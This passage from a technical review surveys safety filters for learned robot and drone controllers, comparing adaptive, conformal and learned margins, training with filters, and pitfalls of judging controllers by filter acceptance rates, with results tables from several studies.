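*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the margin while the machine runs. A network learns the difference between the modeled and measured motion, and the filter adds this estimate to its prediction. Conformal prediction, weighted toward recent errors, then bounds the remaining error, and this bound replaces D in the robust barrier condition. In the paper's simulations, the filter corrects the command 100 times a second, while the bound updates ten times a second and the network twice a second.

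They compared this with two other barrier filters. A robust filter applies an estimated bound on the whole disturbance and does not learn its shape. An adaptive filter estimates the disturbance but assumes that it is a known function of the state multiplied by constant unknown numbers. In simulation, a robot tried to follow a circle inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to hold it outside all the time. An ideal filter would let it move along the obstacle's surface. The averages over ten runs were:

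| Filter | Steady pull: distance from surface | Steady pull: time in violation | Alternating push and pull: distance | Alternating: time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.61 m | 0% | 1.59 m | 0% |
| Adaptive, tuned | 0.10 m | 0% | 0.28 m | 42.5% |
| Learned, approximate error bound | 0.16 m | 0% | 0.36 m | 0% |
| Learned, stricter error bound | 1.10 m | 0% | 2.62 m | 0% |

The adaptive filter worked well when its assumption about the disturbance was right, but failed when the disturbance changed over time. The learned filter kept the robot safe and close to the obstacle in both tests, but only with the approximate bound, which estimates the true disturbance from differences between successive measured states. The stricter bound has stronger theoretical support and avoids this approximation by assuming limits on how fast the motion and the disturbance can change. When the disturbance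 alternated, however, it kept the robot even farther from the obstacle than the robust filter did, losing the performance advantage that motivated the method.

### A drone in the wind

Pan and colleagues then flew a 38-gram quadcopter in a figure of eight while three fans blew at 7.6 m/s. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The learned filters used the approximate bound, with a target of covering 90% of the errors. The averages over five flights were:

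| Filter | Time in violation | Average distance from the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, without wind | 0.00% | 0.13 m |
| Robust | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive, state-dependent disturbance | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Adaptive, constant disturbance | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Learned in flight, from 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Learned in flight, from 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Learned before flight, one stage | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
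| Learned before flight, two stages | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

All four learned versions let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the robust filter, but the drone spent more time in violation. In a 150 s flight, 0.38% of the time in violation is about 0.6 s and 1.43% is about 2 s, compared with 0.1 s for the robust filter. The second stage of training brought the drone 2 cm closer on average and more than tripled the time in violation. The version that began adapting after 4 s of data had the deepest violations, about 12 cm inside the limit on average, whereas the adaptive filters' deepest violations were 6 to 7 cm.

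Pan and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing safety at all times, but their proof shows only that the error bound holds at a given moment with at least 90% probability. A run is certain to be safe only if the bound holds throughout, which is much less likely, as with the single-step bounds in the previous section. Most failures of the bound do no harm, because the drone is far from an obstacle or the wind blows it away from one. The proof does not account for this, though it may be why safety violations were much rarer than 10%.

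Pan and colleagues do not report override rates. Those rates would be hard to interpret with an adaptive margin, because the filter accepts more commands as the margin shrinks, even if the learned controller never changes.

### A margin that depends on what the model has learned

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, give the filter a learned prediction model and let it reject plans for which the model has too little data. The model is a group of networks, each of which predicts the next state and the amount of random noise. Where the networks have seen enough data they tend to agree, and elsewhere their predictions diverge. For each state variable, the filter computes

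noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks).

If the noise variance is 1 and the networks differ with a variance of 0.25, the ratio is 0.8. If they differ with a variance of 4, it is 0.2. The filter accepts a plan only if the average ratio stays above a threshold along the whole predicted tube. It may therefore reject a harmless command early in training and accept it later, when the model has more data.

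In a simulated test with a pole balanced on a cart, the predicted tubes contained all 100,000 sampled paths. For this test, Frauenknecht and colleagues gave the filter the true noise bound and limits on how quickly the system's behaviour changes from state to state. These are often unknown, so their main benchmark used a simpler version without the formal guarantee or the feedback that keeps a tube narrow. On three simulated systems, that version intervened more often than an earlier filter with a similar model, so its acceptance rate was lower, and it led to fewer violations during training. The controllers trained with it performed about as well as ones trained without a filter.

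### A margin that reacts to its own mistakes

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. Their switching filter uses a network that scores how safe a proposed command is. One step later, the filter computes a new score from the next camera image and checks whether the first was too optimistic. It keeps a list of these overestimates and uses one of the larger ones as its margin. An adjustable rate aₜ determines how far down the list it goes:

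aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + λ(a − errₜ).

Here, a is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adaptation, and errₜ is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 if not. Huriot and colleagues tested a = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. With these values, each error lowers aₜ by 0.04, which tends to increase the margin, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. Four steps without an error offset one error, so the long-run error rate is 20%. If a₁ = 0.2, the error rate after T steps differs from the target by at most 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

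This bound holds for any sequence of data, but it limits only the average rate of errors in the learned score, not collisions. A run of 1,000 steps could include up to 217 errors and still satisfy the bound, and all of them could occur while the car is next to an obstacle.

Huriot and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only images. They compared it with a switching filter with a fixed threshold. The averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps were:

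| Filter | Steps with an unsafe score | Steps on the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, a = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, a = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, a = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

With a = 0.2, the adaptive filter overrode slightly fewer steps than the fixed one, yet the number of unsafe steps was about three-quarters lower, probably because it intervened at better moments. Both filters cut the number of goals the car reached per run from about six to about one.

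On a simpler simulated car that steers around two obstacles, the adaptive filter did override more often than the fixed threshold. In the conditions the network was trained on, it used the backup for 22 of about 605 steps per run, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold. Unsafe steps fell from 1.2 to zero.

### What each guarantee assumes about the future

The guarantees depend on different assumptions about errors that have not yet happened:

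| Margin | Proven result | Assumption about future errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint tightening or robust barrier | No violation | Every error stays within the bound |
| Disturbance budget of So and colleagues | No violation | The total effort stays below the budget |
| Ordinary conformal prediction | The next error stays within the margin with a chosen probability | Future errors are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
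| Learned disturbance of Pan and colleagues | The error at a given moment stays within the margin with a chosen probability | The next error resembles recent ones; the stricter version also limits how fast the motion and disturbance change |
| Learned model of Frauenknecht and colleagues | The machine stays inside the predicted tube | The noise is bounded, and the networks are accurate wherever they agree |
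| Adaptive margin of Huriot and colleagues | The long-run share of errors stays at or below a target | None about the data, but the learned score must reflect real safety for the result to be useful |

A worst-case bound is easier to defend when a single violation would be a disaster, because a margin that grows after a mistake may grow too late. An adaptive margin can keep the machine useful if violations do little harm and conditions change often. Engineers can also combine the two, for example with a fixed bound for braking delay, which they can measure on a test bench, and an adaptive margin for wind.

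### Choosing how cautious a robot hand should be

In practice, engineers often choose the degree of caution by trying several settings. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, did this for a robot hand with 16 joints that turns and moves an object to a series of target positions. A violation is a drop. One network moves the object, and a second network, the filter, adds a correction δ to each action. During training, the filter earned a reward of

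1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

at every step until the hand dropped the object. The *correction weight* w sets the price of a correction. At w = 0 corrections are free and the filter intervenes strongly, while at w = 2 they are expensive and the filter stays close to the first network's actions. The filter receives w as an input, so engineers can change it after training.

The filter corrects every action a little. If every change counted as an override, the acceptance rate would be close to zero at any setting, so Chuang and colleagues report the average size of the correction instead.

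They tested five weights in simulation, with 51,200 goals for each weight and object. Each cell below gives the percentage of goals reached and then the percentage that ended in a drop, for the version of the hand that receives the object's exact position:

| Correction weight | Knife | Lightbulb | Rubber duck | Wineglass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.8 / 3.7 | 93.8 / 6.5 | 92.1 / 9.1 | 88.6 / 6.1 |
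| 2 | 94.8 / 3.0 | 96.9 / 2.9 | 92.8 / 7.2 | 91.5 / 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 94.5 / 2.9 | 97.0 / 2.9 | 92.6 / 6.6 | 91.3 / 2.6 |
| 1 | 94.4 / 2.6 | 97.1 / 2.5 | 92.6 / 5.9 | 91.0 / 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 94.4 / 2.5 | 97.2 / 2.4 | 91.3 / 4.5 | 91.3 / 2.5 |
| 0 | 94.3 / 2.1 | 97.3 / 2.2 | 70.4 / 2.5 | 90.1 / 2.4 |

For the lightbulb and the wineglass, the filter reduced drops and also raised the success rate, probably because a dropped object cannot reach its goal. For the rubber duck, however, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0 prevented drops on another 2% of goals, but the hand reached 21% fewer goals. Chuang and colleagues chose 0.5 for the real hand because it prevented most of the drops that a weight of 0 prevented, while lowering the success rate much less. For the duck, it achieved about 70% of the possible reduction in drops.

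How much task performance is lost to caution also depends on how the filter intervenes. Chuang and colleagues ran the duck task with the type of barrier filter used in the racing simulator study. At a setting where the drop rate (4.8%) was similar to the correcting filter's, the hand reached 82% of its goals, compared with 91% with the correcting filter. At the barrier filter's most cautious setting, the drop rate fell to 0.5%, but the hand reached only 9.6% of its goals.

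On the real hand, they tested each object on 300 goals with and without the filter, using cameras that tracked markers on the object:

| Object | Goals reached, no filter | Goals reached, filter | Drops, no filter | Drops, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 288 | 281 | 4 | 1 |
| Lightbulb | 297 | 292 | 2 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 291 | 262 | 7 | 2 |
| Wineglass | 266 | 263 | 3 | 1 |

Overall, drops fell from 16 to 4, and the hand reached 44 fewer goals out of 1,200. If the filter had no effect and the drops were independent, the chance of a split at least this uneven among the 20 drops would be about 1.2%. There were too few drops of any single object to establish an effect for that object. The filter is worth using overall if a drop is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as a missed goal (44/12). This threshold is 5.8 for the duck and 1.5 for the wineglass, so the right setting depends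 on what the hand is holding.

When the hand used a depth camera on its wrist, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46, but 40 of those 46 drops involved wineglasses. The camera's estimates of the wineglass's position were much worse on the real hand than in simulation, and a weight chosen in simulation could not correct for that.

A cautious filter sometimes kept the object safe by stopping the task. In one test, the hand was supposed to keep turning a lightbulb near its fingertips while the arm swung the hand around. It held on to the bulb in seven of ten trials without the filter and all ten with it, but in three of the filtered trials its fingers barely moved. In another test, the hand had to pick up a rubber duck and place it upright, which neither network had practised. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts without the filter and three of ten with it, even at a weight of 1.5, where the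 filter should intervene less.

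## Training a controller together with its filter

A controller trained without a filter learns how the machine responds to its commands. A filter added later sometimes replaces those commands, and the controller has not learned what happens then. For example, if a drone has learned to follow a path that leaves the permitted area, adding a filter may make it chatter at the boundary and fall further and further behind on the path.

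Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured this cost in a simulated game between two four-legged robots. One robot must reach a line before time runs out and the other must stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained controllers with four common methods that discourage violations, then added a filter afterwards. They also trained a controller with the filter in place from the start:

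| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
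| Trained with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

Adding the filter after training made three of the four controllers safer, but three of the four won fewer games. Wu and colleagues explain that these controllers repeatedly output unsafe commands in some states, so the filter intervenes often. The size of each drop is uncertain because repeated training with the same method gave very different win rates. In another version of the game, where both robots attack, the filter changed the win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

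### Three changes to training

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe three changes that work with any filter and any reinforcement learning method. The most basic is to filter the commands during training. If the network proposes u in state x, the machine receives the filter's output φ(x, u), so the next state and the reward are

x′ = f(x, φ(x, u)) and r(x, φ(x, u)).

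The learning algorithm usually stores the proposal u with these results, as if the filter were part of the machine. The filter prevents violations during training only if each run starts in a state from which it can keep the machine safe. The researchers therefore add a *safe reset*, in which the program draws a random starting state, checks whether the filter can find a safe plan from it, and draws again if not.

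Filtered training need not limit what the controller can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves this for the perfect (least-restrictive) filter, which protects the largest safe set. With this filter, the machine always behaves as it would under some safe controller, so it cannot get more reward than the best safe controller. The filter passes every command that the best safe controller proposes, so that controller gets the same reward with the filter as without it. The highest possible reward under the filter therefore equals the reward of the best safe controller. In practice, filters protect a smaller set, and the network can then learn only the best behaviour that its filter allows.

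The theorem does not guarantee a high acceptance rate. A car may drive well even if its controller always proposes "keep going" and the filter has to override it near every wall. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports frequent overrides after training with a filter. Its controllers normally choose both a command and how long to hold it. With the holding time fixed and only the command learned, the filter was active on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum task.

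Filtering alone gives the network little training signal to change proposals that the filter overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *action aliasing*. Suppose a filter limits a robot near a wall to 1 m/s. Proposals of 1.5, 3 and 10 m/s all become 1 m/s and receive the same reward, so the network cannot learn that 1.5 m/s is closer to an acceptable command than 10 m/s.

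The remaining change, a penalty on override size, supplies the missing information:

r_w(x, u) = r(x, φ(x, u)) − w‖u − φ(x, u)‖².

With w = 0.1, the penalties for the three proposals are 0.025, 0.4 and 8.1 points. The older alternative subtracts a constant β whenever the machine violates a constraint. That penalty is applied only after the violation and does not depend on how unsafe the command was. The override penalty has a similar aim to Clement and colleagues' training loss, which penalises predicted violations.

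In principle, the override penalty does not reduce performance, because a network that proposed φ(x, u) instead of u would produce the same motion without incurring the penalty. But many learning algorithms add random variation to the commands, so a network that works close to a constraint incurs the penalty even if its average command is safe. This may explain why Markgraf and colleagues got mixed results with one such algorithm. The penalty clearly improved performance on a pendulum and a quadcopter, helped slightly in controlling a building's energy use, and slightly reduced performance in a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles.

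### Results on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested all three changes on a Crazyflie quadcopter that had to follow a figure of eight extending beyond its permitted area. The reward at each step was exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from the target point in metres, so perfect tracking earns 1 per step. They compared controllers trained with all three changes against controllers trained without a filter, and tested both kinds behind the filter:

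| | Simulation: compared with no violation penalty | Simulation: compared with the best violation penalty | Real drone: compared with no violation penalty | Real drone: compared with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 7.3% higher | 2.0% higher | 20% higher | 1.5% higher |
| Rate of change of the command | 75% lower | 7.8% lower | 35% lower | 7% higher |

Most of these figures are the best over several values of w, so a single controller may not achieve them all. They show that a simple violation penalty also gives much of the improvement in tracking and chattering. On the real drone, with five flights per controller, the filter-trained controller tracked the path only slightly better than the one trained with β = 1, and its commands changed slightly faster.

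The advantage during training was much larger. In simulation, the drone violated a constraint on 0.22% of training steps with all three changes, compared with 82.8% without a filter or penalty and 67.0% with the most effective violation penalty. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the constraints slightly, with a penalty for doing so, so that its solver always had an answer. They also trained the real drone's controllers in simulation, where filtering reduced violations more than 17-fold compared with no penalty and about fivefold compared with β = 1.

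The fastest filtered version also reached a total reward of 200, out of a possible 250, in 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest unfiltered one. However, all three changes together made each step about five times slower, so reaching that reward probably took more computing time. In the more detailed simulator for the real drone, unfiltered steps were only 13% faster, because the simulator took most of the time. Filtered training is therefore most attractive when each step is slow or expensive, as on a physical machine.

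### Training through a learned filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the controller through its filter without a penalty. Their filter F is a neural network that learns at the same time as the controller and adds a correction to each proposed command a. The controller learns to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵏ r(sₖ, F(sₖ, aₖ)), where sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, F(sₖ, aₖ)).

The factor γ is less than 1, so later rewards count less. Safety affects this sum only through the filter's effect on the motion, so engineers don't have to choose how much reward to deduct for a violation. If no command is safe, the filter searches for the one with the least predicted harm.

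To see how much the controller gains from training through the filter, Zhang and colleagues removed that part of the method. They used two simulated tasks that reward the machine for approaching or crossing a limit. One is a point that moves along a line, and the other is a car that drives round a circle between walls:

| | Point: total reward | Point: safe runs | Car: total reward | Car: safe runs |
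|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Controller not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| New controller trained through the finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |

The car lost more than half its reward when its controller did not train through the filter. The full method came close to the point's best possible reward of −219.4. The comparison does not isolate the controller's effect, because the filter also learned from different data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the controller's unsafe proposals filled the filter's training data and made a good filter harder to learn. Testing a separately trained controller with the finished filter would show how much of the lost reward came from the controller alone.

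The method also kept a simulated walking humanoid with 29 joints out of protected areas in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, while retaining 97% of the unfiltered reward. In demonstrations on a real Unitree G1, the robot recovered from a light push and fell away from a protected area after a hard one. The hardware demonstrations did not measure success rates.

### Removing the filter after training

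A filter may seem unnecessary once a network has learned to propose only safe commands. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train a network with a barrier filter and then run it on a humanoid robot without one. They argue that the network has learned the constraint, and that noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on the robot.

For a proposed velocity v, their barrier condition is ∇h·v ≥ −λh, where h is the distance to the nearest obstacle and λ is a positive constant. If v violates this condition, the nearest safe velocity is

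v_safe = v − (∇h·v + λh) ∇h / ‖∇h‖².

This formula needs no solver, so it is fast enough for thousands of simulated robots at once. The training reward also includes the term

min(∇h·v + λh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from a wall, λ is 2 per second, and the network proposes driving straight at the wall at 1.5 m/s. The filter allows 1 m/s. With σ = 0.5, the first part of the term is −0.5 and the rest is e⁻¹ − 1, or −0.63, for a total of −1.13 before weighting, compared with zero for a safe proposal.

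Yang and colleagues tested the effect of each part on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The network trained with only the filter came to depend on it, and without it did worse than a network that had never had one, as one would expect from action aliasing. Nearly all of the safety that the networks learned came from the penalty. Without the filter at test time, the success rate was 91.9% for the network trained with the penalty alone and 92.7% for the one trained with both, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to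 87.6% against 91.7%, so filtering during training may help more in those conditions. Even for the best network, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

On the real Unitree G1, the network avoided obstacles even when its velocity commands pointed straight at them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, on which a network trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The barrier function for the stairs measures the distance from the robot's foot to the next step. This distance is available in simulation, but the robot had no terrain sensing and climbed using only measurements of its own body. A filter based on this function would have needed additional sensing, which shows why some engineers want to do without a filter. The stair tests were demonstrations, though, and give no failure rate to compare with the simulated 7.3%.

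Researchers who keep the filter cite the constraint violations that occur without it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed theirs in simulation, every controller violated constraints, including those trained with large override penalties, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. With the filter, no controller violated them in testing.

An absorbed constraint can also fail when conditions change. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, trained networks to drive a simulated car past pedestrians, then tested each network in 200 runs. They repeated the tests with the pedestrians moved by random offsets. The share of runs in which the car hit a pedestrian was:

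| | Usual positions, filter off | Moved pedestrians, filter off | Filter on, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the filter | 8.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Trained with the filter | 44% | 60% | 0% |

Safe training examples do not guarantee safe behaviour either. *CarryOn* (2026) tested a robot network that other researchers had fine-tuned on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and the network still violated constraints in 52.6% of episodes. The study's own filter reduced violations, but 17.2% of episodes with another network still contained one, compared with 42.0% under an earlier filter.

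The evidence favours keeping the filter on any machine that can measure what the filter needs and run it fast enough. On other machines, training with an override penalty is far better than training without one, but engineers then have to test the network without the filter to establish whether it is safe, because a high acceptance rate in filtered runs is not enough evidence.

### When acceptance rises because the controller is timid

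Acceptance can rise after training because the network has learned safe ways to do its task, or because it has learned to avoid the task. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for going through a doorway but loses an average of 12 in override penalties because its commands vary randomly near the door frame. It loses two points on average by going through and none by staying where it is. If it learns to stay put, its acceptance rate will be 100% even though it never gets through the door.

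Wu and colleagues saw timid behaviour on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, which played their game against a human. Each controller played ten trials as attacker and ten as defender. Only the one trained with the filter also used it in these trials:

| Training method | Attacking: reached the line | Attacking: no violation | Defending: stopped the human | Defending: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
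| With the filter | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| End the run at a violation | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Adaptive penalty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Limit on expected violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The controller trained with a limit on expected violations had a perfect safety record as a defender, but it never stopped the human. Wu and colleagues report that it crossed the field passively and could not challenge the human at close range. A filter would probably have accepted nearly all of its commands, so ranking defenders by acceptance rate would have put the least useful one at or near the top. The same training method produced an attacker that violated a constraint in every trial.

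Ten trials are enough to distinguish seven successful defences from none, since chance would produce a difference that large in about three of 1,000 experiments, but not to distinguish seven from six. The simulated games also show that a safer controller can win less often. In the version where both robots attack, the safest controller was trained with an adaptive penalty and given a filter afterwards. It avoided violations in 91.5% of games and won 44.6%, while the controller trained with the filter avoided them in 90.0% and won 76.5%.

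A network can also learn to satisfy its filter at the expense of something the filter does not check. Ferlez and colleagues trained a network with a filter that protected pedestrians but could change only the steering and ignored the kerb. This network collected 28% more reward than one trained without the filter, and its car hit pedestrians only three times during training. By the end of training, however, its car was hitting the kerb in 30% of runs, compared with 8% for the network trained without the filter. Ferlez and colleagues explain that the filter steers the car away from pedestrians and therefore towards the side of the road. The filter's acceptance rate would not reveal these kerb strikes, because the filter can accept a command that sends the car into the kerb.
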